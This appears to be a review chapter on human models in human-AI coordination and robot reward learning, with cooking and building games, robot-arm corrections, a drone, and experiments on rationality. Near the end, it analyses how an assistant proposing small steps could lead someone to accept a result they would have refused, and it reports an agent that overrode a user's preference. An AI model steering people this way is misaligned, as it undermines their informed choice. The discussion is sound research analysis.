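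The lead over self-play is less certain than that p-value suggests. Carroll and colleagues excluded 41 games, many of them because the participant was getting in the agent's way to see what it would do. With those games included, the lead narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06).

The agents' habits help explain the scores. In one kitchen, the self-play agent used only the top pot. While the person filled the bottom pot, the agent stood waiting for them to serve soup from the top one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, it moved as if everyone would walk in one direction, and kept colliding with people until they gave way. The clone-trained agent used both pots and usually followed the person's choice of direction when it was carrying onions. People also learned to work around the self-play agent's habits, which may be why the clone-trained agent's lead was smaller with people than in simulation. A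 clone doesn't adapt like this, so an agent that trains with one can't learn to take advantage of people's ability to adapt.

### Practising with many partners

Carroll and colleagues considered another explanation for their result. The clone played erratically, so it may have helped by exposing the agent to more situations, whether or not it resembled a person. They thought this unlikely, but Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, showed that variety alone could help a lot.

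1. Train 32 agents by self-play from different random starting points, so that they settle on different habits.
2. Keep three versions of each agent: untrained, half as good as its final version, and fully trained.
3. Train a new agent to score as highly as possible with all 96 partners, which no longer learn, so the new agent has to do the adapting.

The weaker versions were essential. The table shows how many soups the new agent and a simulated partner delivered per game, with and without weaker versions among the agent's practice partners.

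| Test partner | Practised with all three versions | Practised with fully trained versions only |
|---|---|---|
| Clone of human play | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| Self-play agents of varied skill | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 |

Strouse and colleagues then had 114 participants each play 20 one-minute games with different agents. Teams with the new agent delivered significantly more soups than teams with a self-play agent, an agent from a group that had trained together, or an agent that had practised with a clone. Participants also preferred the new agent, though only slightly over the clone-trained one (p = 0.047).

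The set of practice partners works like a prior, because it determines which kinds of people the agent is prepared for. For instance, participants rarely moved. An agent that has practised with beginners is used to partners who stand still, but a fully trained agent hardly ever sees its own copy do so.

The study doesn't show that human data is useless, because the clone learned from only 12,000 time steps per kitchen, compared with 18,000 in the 2019 study, and the agent trained with it practised with no other human model. Strouse and colleagues suggest combining varied partners with humanlike ones.

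Their method also assumes that everyone wants what the game rewards. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a person who dislikes onions and cooks only with tomatoes. An agent trained by this method ignored the preference and added onions to the tomato soups, which made them worthless. All 96 of its practice partners had pursued the same points, so its training had not prepared it for someone with other preferences.

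Later studies have varied the partners in other ways. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested four agents with 25 participants in the ring-shaped kitchen. Only the agent trained for a range of conventions scored higher than the 3.25 that people averaged with an expert human partner (p = 0.045). *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) tested agents with 40 participants and again found that training with varied and deliberately suboptimal partners helped agents play with people. Human-agent teams still generally scored lower than teams of two agents, which the paper attributes to differences in participants' experience with the game.

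Carroll and colleagues also suggested training one agent for many kitchens, because it might then need more general ways of coordinating. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) varies both kitchens and partners, and reports that its method worked better with people than earlier methods did in the two kitchens tested. Two other recent papers change how agents are tested. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) uses four-minute games, partly to give the agent time to adapt to its partner. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) adds teams of three, in kitchens where nobody can do well alone.

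### Consistent mistakes

An agent trained with varied partners may cooperate well, but it has no explicit human model to predict people or infer what they want. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022) proposed such a model in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*. It can in principle do both, and it needs no human data in advance if the reward is known.

The experiments start from a flaw in the usual Boltzmann model, which treats each mistake as independent of earlier ones. For example, a person might walk to work by route A four days in a row although route B is shorter. If the robot has already been given the person's goal of getting to work quickly, the Boltzmann model learns nothing from those four days and still predicts route B on the fifth. People have habits, so route A is a much better guess.

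Laidlaw and Dragan apply the exponential formula to whole policies instead of single choices:

P(π) ∝ exp(β × J(π))

Here π is a policy and J(π) is the total reward it earns on average. The prior therefore makes good policies more likely than bad ones. It also favours policies that nearly always take the same action in the same situation. Bayes' rule then updates the prior as the person acts.

As a simplified example, suppose 70% of commuters take route B on 95 days in 100, and the other 30% take route A just as regularly. The robot initially gives a new commuter a 0.32 probability of taking route A. It raises this to 0.85 after seeing the commuter take route A once, and to 0.95 after four days of route A.

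A game has too many policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan trained a neural network that turns 1,000 random numbers into a policy. They rewarded it for producing policies that were good and varied. They then sampled 50,000 policies, had each play a game, and trained a second network to predict a player's next action from the earlier ones.

The researchers tested the predictions on recordings from the 2019 study. In all three kitchens they tried, the ordinary Boltzmann model did no better than chance. The new model did nearly as well as a clone trained on human games, although it learned about each player only from the current game, which lasted about three minutes. Part of this success came from predicting that people would stand still, which they did in most time steps. When the researchers left those steps out, the Boltzmann model did better than before, but the new model and the clone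 still beat it.

An agent that practised with the new model also outperformed one that practised with Boltzmann-rational partners. The test partner was a clone, so this result is weaker evidence about real people than the 2019 and 2021 experiments. Letting the agent remember its partner's earlier actions made little difference, which Laidlaw and Dragan suspect is because agents with memory are harder to train. The gain may therefore have come from practising with varied partners, as in the study by Strouse and colleagues, rather than from working out each partner's habits.

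In these tests, the robot was given the person's goal. When a robot isn't given the goal, assuming that people are consistent won't help it tell a habit from a preference.

### Building a house from someone else's plan

*AssistanceZero* uses an assistance game set in a version of Minecraft, where players build with blocks. Only the person can see the house they are supposed to build, so the assistant has to find out what the person wants. Both players gain a point for each correct change to the structure and lose one for each wrong change.

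The best assistant trained with a standard trial-and-error learning method built only 7% of the house. Most of its early attempts to place a block were wrong, so it learned to do very little. The researchers' own method separates working out the goal from deciding what to do.

1. A network reads everything both players have done so far. It predicts which block belongs at each position and what the person will do next.
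2. A search program tries out sequences of the assistant's actions, using the predicted human actions to see where they lead and the predicted house to score them.
3. The assistant acts on the search results, and the network learns from what happens.

The assistant had to train with a simulated person because training took about eight million time steps, and the researchers had recordings of only five people in 18 building sessions. In half of the sessions the person built alone, and in the other half an experienced player helped without seeing the plan.

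The researchers compared eight human models. Two maximised the reward without human data. Three were clones, trained on the solo sessions, the assisted sessions or both. The other three were hybrids, each combining one of the clones with planning. In the table, the log loss is for predictions of people building alone. The last three columns show how much of the house each model finished without help. The clone and the hybrids shown learned from all 18 sessions.

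| Human model | Log loss | After 3 minutes | After 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-maximising, trained by trial and error | 12.2 | 79% | 99% | 100% |
| Reward-maximising, trained with search | 6.9 | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Clone | 1.9 | 9% | 41% | 71% |
| Hybrid, c = 50 | 1.9 | 21% | 65% | 88% |
| Hybrid, c = 30 | 2.0 | 26% | 75% | 91% |
| Hybrid, c = 10 | 2.3 | 39% | 82% | 92% |
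| People | – | 25% | 80% | 95% |

The first model's log loss of 12.2 is worse than guessing uniformly among the game's more than 20,000 possible actions, which would score about 10. The clone predicted single actions best but built too slowly, probably because its small errors accumulated, as they do in driving simulations.

The clones also predicted better when they had a memory of what the person had done. Without it, the best clone's log loss rose from 1.9 to 2.1. This fits Laidlaw and Dragan's argument that people are consistent, although memory also helps a clone recognise how skilled a player is.

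### How the hybrid works

The hybrid looks ahead like a game-playing program but starts from what the clone thinks a person would do. It simulates many possible futures, and in each one it tries the action with the highest value of

Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + n(a))

Q(a) is how well action a has turned out so far, P(a) is the clone's probability for it, N is the number of futures already tried, and n(a) is how many of them began with a. The second term steers the search towards actions that people often take, and shrinks as the search tries them. The hybrid is more likely to take an action the more often the search has tried it. It therefore behaves roughly like a planner that is penalized for departing from the clone, and c sets the size of that penalty.

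Suppose the clone gives a wasted move, with a value of 0, a 60% probability and a correct block, with a value of 1, a 40% probability. After 100 simulated futures, the formula lowers the probability of the wasted move to about 52% if c is 30, and to about 36% if c is 10. The hybrid still hesitates and wanders as people do, but less than the clone.

The researchers chose a c of 30 partly because it matched people's building speed, so the close match in the table is not independent evidence for the model. The stronger evidence is that a single setting got both the speed and the individual actions nearly right, which neither the clone nor the reward-maximising models did.

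They then trained an assistant with each of the eight models and tested every assistant with all eight. The hybrids produced the best assistants, which got the most of the house built and needed the fewest actions from the simulated person. The reward-maximising models produced the worst.

The paper takes this as evidence against modelling people as rational, but the building speeds suggest a more specific reason. Both reward-maximising models finished at least 96% of the house within five minutes, so an assistant that practised with them had little time to help and saw few human mistakes. The clone left plenty to do, but its accumulated errors probably led to half-built houses unlike those of real people. The hybrid let the assistant practise with a partner whose actions and overall progress both resembled a person's.

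Anyone choosing the model with the best prediction score would have picked the clone. Jiang and colleagues found a similar mismatch in their handover simulations, where the most lifelike giver was the worst practice partner. The Minecraft comparison somewhat favours the hybrids, because three of the eight test partners were hybrids and three more were the clones used to build those hybrids.

### The test with participants

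Sixteen people took part in the final experiment. Each built one house five times, first for practice and then in four conditions: alone, with the AssistanceZero assistant, with an assistant trained by imitation, and with an expert human who couldn't see the plan. The order varied so that practice would not favour any condition, and participants weren't told what kind of assistant they had.

| Assistant | Helpfulness out of 5 (90% confidence interval) |
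|---|---|
| Trained by imitation | 1.7 (1.4 to 2.0) |
| AssistanceZero, trained with the hybrid | 3.1 (2.7 to 3.5) |
| Human expert | 4.0 (3.5 to 4.5) |

With the AssistanceZero assistant, participants also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks than when they built alone. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. When a person removed one or two wrong blocks, the assistant often removed the others of the same kind. It did this because it treats the person's actions as evidence about the goal, and nobody had programmed the behavior separately.

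The imitation-trained assistant first learned to predict building by training on 10,000 of the clone's sessions, with the plans hidden. It then learned to assist from the nine recorded sessions with an expert helper. Because it had so few examples of good help, its low score is weak evidence of what imitation could achieve with more data.

Participants worked only with the assistant trained on the hybrid, so the evidence that the hybrid trains better assistants than a clone comes entirely from simulation. A direct test would give participants two assistants that differed only in the simulated person they were trained with.

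### Proposals that are hard to check

A wrong block in Minecraft is easy to see and takes one action to remove. If an assistant proposes a rewritten program or a new floor plan, the person may have to study it before they can tell whether it is any good. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, add this effort to the human model. The probability that the person accepts a proposal is

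P(accept) = 1 / (1 + exp(−κ × [gain − ρ × g(d)]))

The gain is how much better the proposal is for the person than what they have now, and d is the distance between the two. The function g converts this distance into effort, ρ is how much weight this person gives to effort, and κ has the same role as β. Without the effort term, this would be the Boltzmann formula for a choice between accepting and rejecting.

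In the paper's example, the gain equals the distance, g(d) is d², κ is 1 and ρ is 0.5. The last column of the table gives the Fisher information, a measure of how much one answer reveals about ρ.

| Distance of the proposal | Probability of acceptance | Information about ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 12.1 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 4.5 |

The most informative proposal is one the person will probably reject. Zhu and colleagues prove this generally for their model, provided effort eventually grows faster than the gain. An assistant that only tries to get its next proposal accepted will therefore be slow to learn how much the person can check.

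The planner looks two proposals ahead and considers what it would learn from each possible answer. In one simulation, the user wanted to reach the end of one of four branches, and the assistant could make five proposals. When checking took a lot of effort, the planner succeeded in 52% of runs, compared with 22% for an assistant that also learned about the user but looked only one proposal ahead. An assistant given the user's preferences and limits from the start succeeded in 99%. When checking took little effort, the extra planning did not help.

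These users were simulated and followed the formula that the planner assumed. A real person who dislikes big changes could give the same answers as someone who finds them hard to check, so an assistant with this model would offer both of them smaller steps. Smaller steps help the person who has trouble checking, but the person who dislikes big changes could accept each one and end up with a result they would have refused if they had seen it all at once.

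### From game partners to physical robots

Collisions in Overcooked briefly delay the players, but a robot arm that keeps moving into someone until they give way could injure them. A score based on completed tasks would barely differ between a near miss and a comfortable distance. People may also behave differently beside a heavy machine than beside a cartoon cook, for instance by watching it instead of their own work. A human model fitted to game recordings would not include such changes in behavior.

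Physical robots also can't practise as these agents did. Strouse and colleagues trained each agent for a billion time steps, with some partners that acted at random. A robot would need a simulator for that, and the simulator would have to reproduce how people move and react as well as which task they choose next. The games gave the agents an exact view of their surroundings, whereas a robot may not see that a cup is full. If it spills the coffee, it can't undo the spill the way a misplaced block can be removed.

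The games that Carroll and colleagues excluded may be more relevant to robots than the ones they kept. Some participants ignored the cooking and got in the agent's way to see what it would do. A robot in a shopping centre will meet people like that too, and must be safe around them even if they never cooperate.

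## Experiments with people: wrong assumptions about what people care about

The designers of the cooking and building games knew the kinds of things a player could want, but the designers of a household robot can't list everything its user might mind. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a robot arm that carries a cup too close to a woman's body. She pushes the arm away. The robot has a feature for the cup's height above the table but none for its distance from people. Her push also happens to lower the arm, so the robot infers that she wants the cup closer to the table.

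### How the robot learns the wrong thing

The robot scores each path by its cost, which is a reward with the sign reversed:

cost(path) = θ₁Φ₁(path) + θ₂Φ₂(path) + …

Each Φ is a feature added up along the path, such as the cup's height, and each θ is the weight of that feature. The robot follows the path with the lowest cost. When someone pushes the arm, the robot bends its planned path in the direction of the push and treats the result as the path the person wants. It then updates the weights:

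new θ = θ − α × [Φ(bent path) − Φ(planned path)]

Here α sets how much the robot learns from one push. Suppose height adds up to 10 along the planned path and 8 along the bent one, and α is 0.5. The weight on height rises by 1, so the robot carries the cup lower from then on, but it may still pass just as close to the woman.

As in the sugar bowl example, keeping track of uncertainty doesn't prevent the mistake, because Bayes' rule only compares the preferences on the robot's list with one another.

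### β as a measure of confidence

To address this, Bobu and colleagues estimate a new β from each push. A low β means that no preference on the robot's list explains the push well, so the robot learns less from that push.

The estimate assumes that people don't push harder than they need to. The robot calculates u*, the gentlest push that would have changed its known features by the same amount, and compares it with the actual push u. In the form that Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues gave in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), the estimate is

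β = k / (2λ × (‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

where k is the number of dimensions in which the person can push and λ is how much people mind the effort. As a simplified example, suppose k is 2, λ is 1, and only downward force changes the cup's height. A push of 3 units down and 0.5 sideways gives a β of 4. A push of 1 unit down and 3 sideways gives 0.11, because most of that effort would have been wasted if the person had wanted a lower cup.

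The new update multiplies the old one by a factor w between 0 and 1:

new θ = θ − α × w × [Φ(bent path) − Φ(planned path)]

The factor w is the robot's estimate of the probability that its features explain the push. It is A / (A + B), where

- A is P(explained | β) × exp(−new θ · ΔΦ), and
- B is P(not explained | β) × the height, at ΔΦ, of a bell curve centred on zero.

ΔΦ is the change in the features. Because A contains the new θ, the robot solves the equation numerically. If w is 1, this is the old rule, and if w is 0, the robot ignores the push. When w is 0.1, the push in the first example raises the weight on height by 0.1 instead of 1.

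To learn which values of β count as low, the researchers had 12 people push a seven-jointed arm to change the cup's height, angle or distance from them. They calculated β for each push, varying which features were on the robot's list. β was close to 0 when the list left out the feature the person was correcting, and significantly higher when the list included it (p = 0.002).

### The experiment with corrections

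Twelve people, ten of them with a technical background, then corrected the arm while it was learning. In two tasks the arm carried the cup too high, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. For each fault, the robot had the relevant feature in one task and lacked it in the other. Every participant did all four tasks with both update rules, in random order and without knowing how the rules worked.

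The researchers measured regret as the difference in features between the path the arm took and the path it should have taken. Regret was significantly lower with the new rule when the robot lacked the relevant feature (p = 0.001), but there was no detectable difference when the robot had it (p = 0.999). Participants also reported less unintended learning with the new rule (p = 0.005). They did not feel that the robot understood or completed the task better, which makes sense because ignoring a push doesn't reveal what the person wanted.

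The researchers showed participants the correct path before each task, so everyone pursued the same assigned goal. They had also calibrated the robot with corrections of the features they later removed. In a home, nobody would have calibrated the robot for the missing feature.

In the 2020 paper, Bobu and colleagues also suggest that instead of just learning less when β is low, a robot working jointly with someone could stop and ask for clarification. For the woman with the cup near her body, that would be much better than having the robot dismiss her push and carry on. Simulations of obedience have already shown that a robot with missing features can be very bad at judging when to overrule people.

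### From pushes to demonstrations

The 2020 paper extends the method to demonstrations, in which a person guides the arm along the whole path. The robot has time to consider preferences and confidence together, so it applies Bayes' rule to every combination of θ and β, using

P(path | θ, β) ∝ exp(−β × θ · Φ(path))

Doubling θ and halving β leaves these probabilities unchanged, so β is meaningful only when the length of θ is fixed. The researchers therefore gave every θ the same length. They used 19 directions for θ and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100.

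Twelve people guided the arm from a cupboard to a table, past a laptop. The robot's features were efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop.

| What people tried to do | Was the feature on the list? | What the robot inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | The right preference, with high β for 10 of the 12 demonstrations |
| Keep the cup away from their body | No | No clear preference, and very low β |
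| The same, from a different starting position | No | From some demonstrations, a confident but wrong preference for avoiding the laptop |
| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | Unclear from one demonstration, right from all 12 together |

The third row shows that β can be high even when the robot's model uses the wrong feature. From that starting position, some paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, so the wrong feature explained them well. Other people took a short path past the laptop, and with all 12 demonstrations combined, the robot's confidence was low again.

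A longer list of features makes this error more likely, because some combination of them will nearly fit any single demonstration. This is a drawback of the otherwise sensible advice to give robots too many features rather than too few. Bobu and colleagues expect that only more, and more varied, demonstrations can reveal the error.

### A drone that doubts its forecast

A robot that only has to keep out of someone's way can use β in the same manner. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, tested this with a small drone that shares a room with a pedestrian. The drone uses the Boltzmann formula, and the value of a step is

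Q = −(length of the step) − (distance left to the goal)

Suppose the pedestrian is 10 metres from the goal and can take a one-metre step in any of four directions. With β at 10, the drone's model assigns a probability of 0.9999 to a step towards the goal. With β at 0.05, that probability is 0.26 and the other directions are almost as likely, so the predicted positions soon spread over much of the room.

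The drone updates its belief about β after every step. If it starts with these two values equally likely and the pedestrian steps sideways, the low value becomes about 9,000 times as likely as the high one. It then takes about seven steps towards the goal to bring the odds back to even. The drone therefore becomes cautious very quickly and regains its confidence slowly. (The actual method uses about ten values of β and gradually discounts old observations, which speeds up the recovery.)

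The drone accepts only paths on which it estimates the chance of a collision at 1% or less, so a cautious, wide forecast of where a person will walk leaves it fewer paths. To measure this effect, Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them around a simulated drone. In one scenario, people walked straight to a goal that the drone knew. In another, they avoided a coffee spill that it didn't know about. In the third, they visited two known goals and then an unknown one. The table compares a drone that estimated β with two drones whose β was fixed, one at 0.05 and the other at 10.

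| Scenario | Closest distance to the person | Travel time |
|---|---|---|
| Known goal | Similar for all three | Similar for all three |
| Unknown spill | Greater when the drone estimated β | Shorter than with either fixed β |
| Unknown goal | Similar for all three | Several seconds shorter than with either fixed β |

Estimating β therefore made the drone somewhat safer and, on average, no slower. More surprisingly, the drone that always had low confidence in its forecast came closer to people at the spill than the one that adjusted that confidence, so constant caution worked less well than detecting when the model failed.

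The 1% limit doesn't guarantee that a path's actual risk stays below 1%. The drone treats the risk at a path's most dangerous moment as the risk of the whole path. This underestimates the risk, so the drone relies on frequent replanning to compensate. The estimate also depends on the forecast being right. The walkers were recordings, so they couldn't dodge the drone or be startled by it.

### A careless person or an incomplete robot

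A low β can mean that the person acted carelessly, or that they acted sensibly for a reason that isn't on the robot's list. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't separate a missing feature from a wrong model of how people choose. In their demonstrations near the table, for example, the best path by the robot's formula drops straight to the tabletop and stays just above it, but most people lowered the cup gradually. The robot therefore interpreted single demonstrations as clumsy, even though it had the right feature.

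The drone doesn't need to identify the cause, since its forecast was too narrow either way. A robot assistant does, because the two causes require different responses. If the person is careless, the robot should collect more corrections and average out the errors. If a feature is missing, more corrections of the same kind won't help, and the robot needs a new feature. The normal level of β can also differ between kinds of feedback, so a designer who wants the robot to react below some threshold has to account for that.

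### Teaching a missing feature

Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, have the robot treat a low β as a sign that a feature is missing and ask the person to teach it. To teach "distance from the laptop", the person places the robot's hand above the laptop and moves it away until the distance feels comfortable. The researchers call this movement a *feature trace*. The robot assumes that the feature is near 1 at the start, falls along the way and is near 0 at the end, and it trains a neural network φ to match. To allow for unsteady hands, it uses a Boltzmann formula for each pair of positions:

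P(s ranks above s′) = exp(φ(s)) / (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′)))

Every pair of positions along a trace is a training example, so a trace with 39 positions, the average in the study, supplies 741 examples. A demonstration is less informative about any one feature because it shows only the result of weighing all the features against each other. It also rarely passes through places the person wants to avoid, such as the space above the laptop.

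An expert first taught the robot features on a real arm, and the researchers compared the results with inverse reinforcement learning, which used demonstrations to train a neural network reward. Feature teaching came closer to the true reward at every amount of data, up to ten traces or ten demonstrations, even though the demonstrations contained more positions.

Twelve people with technical backgrounds then taught three features, giving ten traces for each. They used a simulator because the pandemic ruled out meeting in person. Their features were much better than untrained ones and not significantly worse than the expert's (p = 0.096). Rewards built on these features were also more accurate than rewards learned from an expert's demonstrations on the real arm (p < 0.0001), though an expert supplied the corrections that set the weights. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*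 (2022) extends the approach so that robots can also learn before they start work, not only when someone corrects them.

The researchers told participants which feature to teach, but someone who pushes a robot away in annoyance may not know exactly what bothered them. A concern such as comfort also has no obvious starting or ending position.

### Asking which movements are alike

People who can't name what matters to them may still be able to say which movements seem alike. In *SIRL*, Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023) show a person three movements of a robot arm and ask which two are most similar. The person can judge two movements similar because both stay near the table and far from the laptop, even if they look very different.

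A neural network turns each movement into a short list of numbers, which then serve as features. For each answer, it receives the penalty

max(d(similar pair) − d(dissimilar pair) + α, 0)

where d is the squared distance between two lists and α is now a safety margin. The penalty is zero once the dissimilar movement is farther away by at least that margin. Afterwards, the robot learns an individual's reward from that person's choices between movements, using the features it has already learned.

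Ten people, mostly with technical backgrounds, each answered 100 similarity questions and then made 100 choices according to an assigned preference. The features a network learned from the similarity answers predicted the true features about twice as well as those of an untrained network. They also improved predictions of people's choices (p = 0.025), though by much less than in simulation. A network trained on nine participants' answers also beat the untrained network when tested on the tenth participant (p = 0.043).

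The method saves data because users share the features. The group needed 1,000 answers to build them, but a new user could benefit without answering any similarity questions. Some participants found it hard to compare movements that differed in two ways at once. The researchers had explained the two relevant features beforehand, so the study doesn't show whether similarity questions can uncover a concern that nobody has mentioned.

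In simulation, a network trained on other people's choices often did worse than an untrained one, because it had learned misleading features from those choices and so had a wrong inductive bias.

### Letting a language model suggest what matters

Language models are an easier source of suggestions, since they are trained on a great deal of text about what people mind. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) combines demonstrations with instructions such as "Stay away from the laptop". A language model uses the instruction to mark which of the 19 numbers describing the scene are relevant. Training then penalizes the reward network if its output changes when a number marked irrelevant changes. This is less drastic than deleting those numbers, which would prevent the robot from using any that the language model had marked irrelevant by mistake.

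If the instruction is only "Stay away", a language model compares the demonstration with the shortest path to the same place. If the person's path curves around the laptop, the instruction probably means "Stay away from the laptop". Hwang and colleagues report results up to 15% better than earlier methods that use language, with up to 4.7 times less data.

In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) ask a language model which features a typical person would consider necessary for the task, and use the answer to shorten the list before the robot looks for gaps in what it has learned. This saves the user from pointless questions about the fruit bowl, but it assumes that the user is typical. Someone with a severe apple allergy might want the cup kept well away from the apple, but the robot would already have dropped the cup's distance from the apple as a feature.

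### Asking about what the demonstrations left out

Merker and colleagues address the ambiguity of a low β one feature at a time. They give each feature its own β, so the probability of a demonstration becomes

P(path | θ, β) ∝ exp(β₁θ₁Φ₁(path) + β₂θ₂Φ₂(path) + …)

The robot uses rewards here, so there is no minus sign. If a person doesn't care about the laptop, θ for that feature is 0. If they care but forget about it while keeping the cup upright, β is 0. The product of θ and β is 0 in both cases, so the two people's demonstrations look the same.

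The robot can still identify features that people probably neglected, because these vary more between demonstrations than the features people attend to. It compares the variation with what it has seen in simulation, then tells the person, for example, that it is uncertain how to handle the distance to the laptop. The person gives new demonstrations with that feature in mind, and the robot gives the feature a high β when it learns from them.

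Twelve people tried this with a real arm, giving three new demonstrations in each of two tasks. In one condition the robot named the feature, in another it showed its current behaviour, and in a third it only asked for more demonstrations. The learned reward improved by 0.021 on a normalised scale when the robot named the feature, and got worse by 0.016 and 0.018 in the other two conditions (p < 0.001 for both comparisons). These differences are small, and they combine the effect of the explanation with that of the adjusted β. The robot always named the right feature because the researchers had chosen it.

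*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) later replaced the extra demonstrations with choices between two movements. The robot first corrects the prior it got from the demonstrations. It keeps what it learned about well-taught features, treats all weights as equally plausible for neglected ones, and assumes weights close to zero for irrelevant ones. It then picks the pair of movements whose comparison should reveal the most, usually a pair that differs in a neglected feature.

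In simulation, the corrected prior improved the reward by 13.0% on average after five questions and by 11.3% after ten, compared with a standard method that also chose informative questions. The largest gain in any setting was 30.8%.

Twelve people then answered ten questions in each of two tasks, under four conditions. The robot used either the standard or the corrected prior, and either gave an explanation naming the neglected feature or gave none. Both the corrected prior and the explanation improved the learned reward (p < 0.001 for each), and together they helped more than the sum of their separate effects (p = 0.002). Explanations also made the questions easier to answer and reduced the reported workload. Participants rated the physical demand at 3.8, compared with 31.7 among the people who had given new demonstrations in the earlier study, but their overall workload was not significantly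 lower.

However, participants did not significantly prefer the explanations (p = 0.23). One participant was unsure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others, and the simulations suggest the same difficulty. A person who attends only to the laptop reveals how they feel about it, but not how much height or tilt they would accept to avoid it. When the demonstrations had neglected just one feature, rewards learned with explanations improved over the first few questions and then got worse. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the person's attention again as the gap closes, but have not yet tested this.

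In this study too, the researchers told participants what to care about and told the robot which features the demonstrations had neglected. A robot that has to find these features itself can discard something it had learned correctly, and in the simulations such mistakes gave it a worse start. The robot also can't ask about a feature that isn't on its list. If the user minds the arm's noise and the robot has no feature for noise, it will ask about laptops and tables, and someone will still have to notice the gap and teach it the feature.

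## Experiments with people: wrong assumptions about how well people choose

Even if a robot knows everything a person might care about, it still has to judge how reliably the person's actions reflect their preferences. The same person may answer a question carefully and steer a robot arm badly. If the robot assumes the same β for both, it may mistake steering errors for preferences and give too little weight to clear answers.

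### A separate β for each kind of feedback

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, tested whether measuring β separately for each kind of feedback is worth the effort. They studied demonstrations, comparisons between two paths, and emergency stops, where the person chooses when the robot should stop. The robot had to learn how much a person valued each of four tile colours on a grid.

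To measure β, the researchers assign the person a reward function, such as "red tiles are good and blue ones bad", and ask for feedback that fits it. Because this reward is known, the robot can look for the β that makes the feedback most probable, then use that β to infer unknown rewards. In simulation, five pieces of feedback on each of four known rewards were enough to recover β with an average error of about 0.05.

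The researchers compared this with the common practice of setting β to 1. When simulated people were noisier than β = 1 implies, the robot with the default β did much worse. When they were more reliable, it did about as well as a robot with the right β. Overestimating β therefore does more harm than underestimating it.

To see why, suppose someone at the table with two cups wants A but reaches towards B. A robot with β at 1 assigns this mistake a probability of 27%, but a robot with β at 5 assigns it only 0.7%, so a single mistake leads it to nearly rule out A. A robot with too low a β needs more evidence to infer which cup the person wants, but it recovers easily from the person's mistakes.

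Ghosal and colleagues also argue that if a person never errs, the true reward is among the best-fitting ones whatever β the robot assumes. The robot can still misjudge how strong a preference is, since error-free choices don't reveal that. In their simulations, underestimating β made the inferred reward values less accurate without making the robot's decisions noticeably worse. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar asymmetry in grid worlds. With little data, its method worked best when it assumed a β below the true one.

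A measured β can help even when people's errors aren't random. In simulations, it improved inference from people with a short-sighted bias but not from people with an optimistic one.

### When a comparison tells the robot more

Ghosal and colleagues found that a demonstration, which is a choice among all possible paths, reveals more than a comparison between two paths only if people choose reliably enough. An erratic person who can choose any path will often choose an uninformative one, whereas a comparison can leave the uninformative paths out.

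As a simplified example, suppose a person wants one of four cups, all equally likely, on a shelf that also holds 16 objects they don't want. Taking the right cup is worth 1 and taking anything else is worth 0. The robot can let the person pick anything from the shelf or ask them to choose between two of the cups. The table shows how much the robot learns on average about which cup they want, in bits (a yes-or-no answer can provide at most one bit).

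| β | Free choice from the shelf | Choice between two cups |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 1.65 | 0.47 |

The robot therefore needs β both to choose its question and to interpret the answer. Which use matters more depends on how the robot's assumed β is wrong. In one simulation, people's β was 10 for comparisons and only 0.1 for demonstrations, and a robot that assumed 1 for both lost most by asking the wrong kind of question. In another, the robot assumed a β of 10 for people whose true β was 1 or less, and it lost more by giving their answers too much weight.

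Seven people then each gave 25 demonstrations and 25 comparisons in an experiment. Ghosal and colleagues deliberately made demonstrating hard. The marker moved six times a second and kept going in the same direction if the person didn't press a key in time. For the comparisons, participants had as long as they liked and could see how many steps each path spent on each colour. The robot measured β on four of a person's assigned rewards and then tried to infer the fifth.

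Using the measured β instead of the default of 1 improved inference from demonstrations (p = 0.02). It made no detectable difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), where people chose almost perfectly. The benefit was clearest when the robot could decide which kind of feedback to request (p = 0.0001). The paper doesn't give the participants' fitted values. The researchers built in the difference in difficulty, so the experiment can't show that people are generally better at comparing than at demonstrating.

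### People who avoid risk

Some errors are systematic, and no value of β can capture them. The Boltzmann formula never gives a worse option a higher probability than a better one, so if most people choose the worse of two options, its closest prediction is an even split.

Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, studied choices under risk, where people often do this. They kept the exponential formula but replaced the expected reward with a value from cumulative prospect theory, a model of risky choice from behavioural economics. One of its functions turns a reward R into the value a person perceives:

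v(R) = R^a if R ≥ 0, and −λ × (−R)^b if R < 0

If a and b are below 1, each extra point matters less than the one before. If λ is above 1, losses weigh more than equal gains. The other function turns a probability p into the weight a person gives it:

w(p) = p^c / (p^c + (1 − p)^c)^(1/c)

If c is 1, people weigh probabilities correctly. If c is below 1, they tend to overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. The value of c can differ between gains and losses. When an action has several outcomes, the model applies w to cumulative probabilities, such as the chance of winning at least 50 points, and subtracts to get each outcome's weight.

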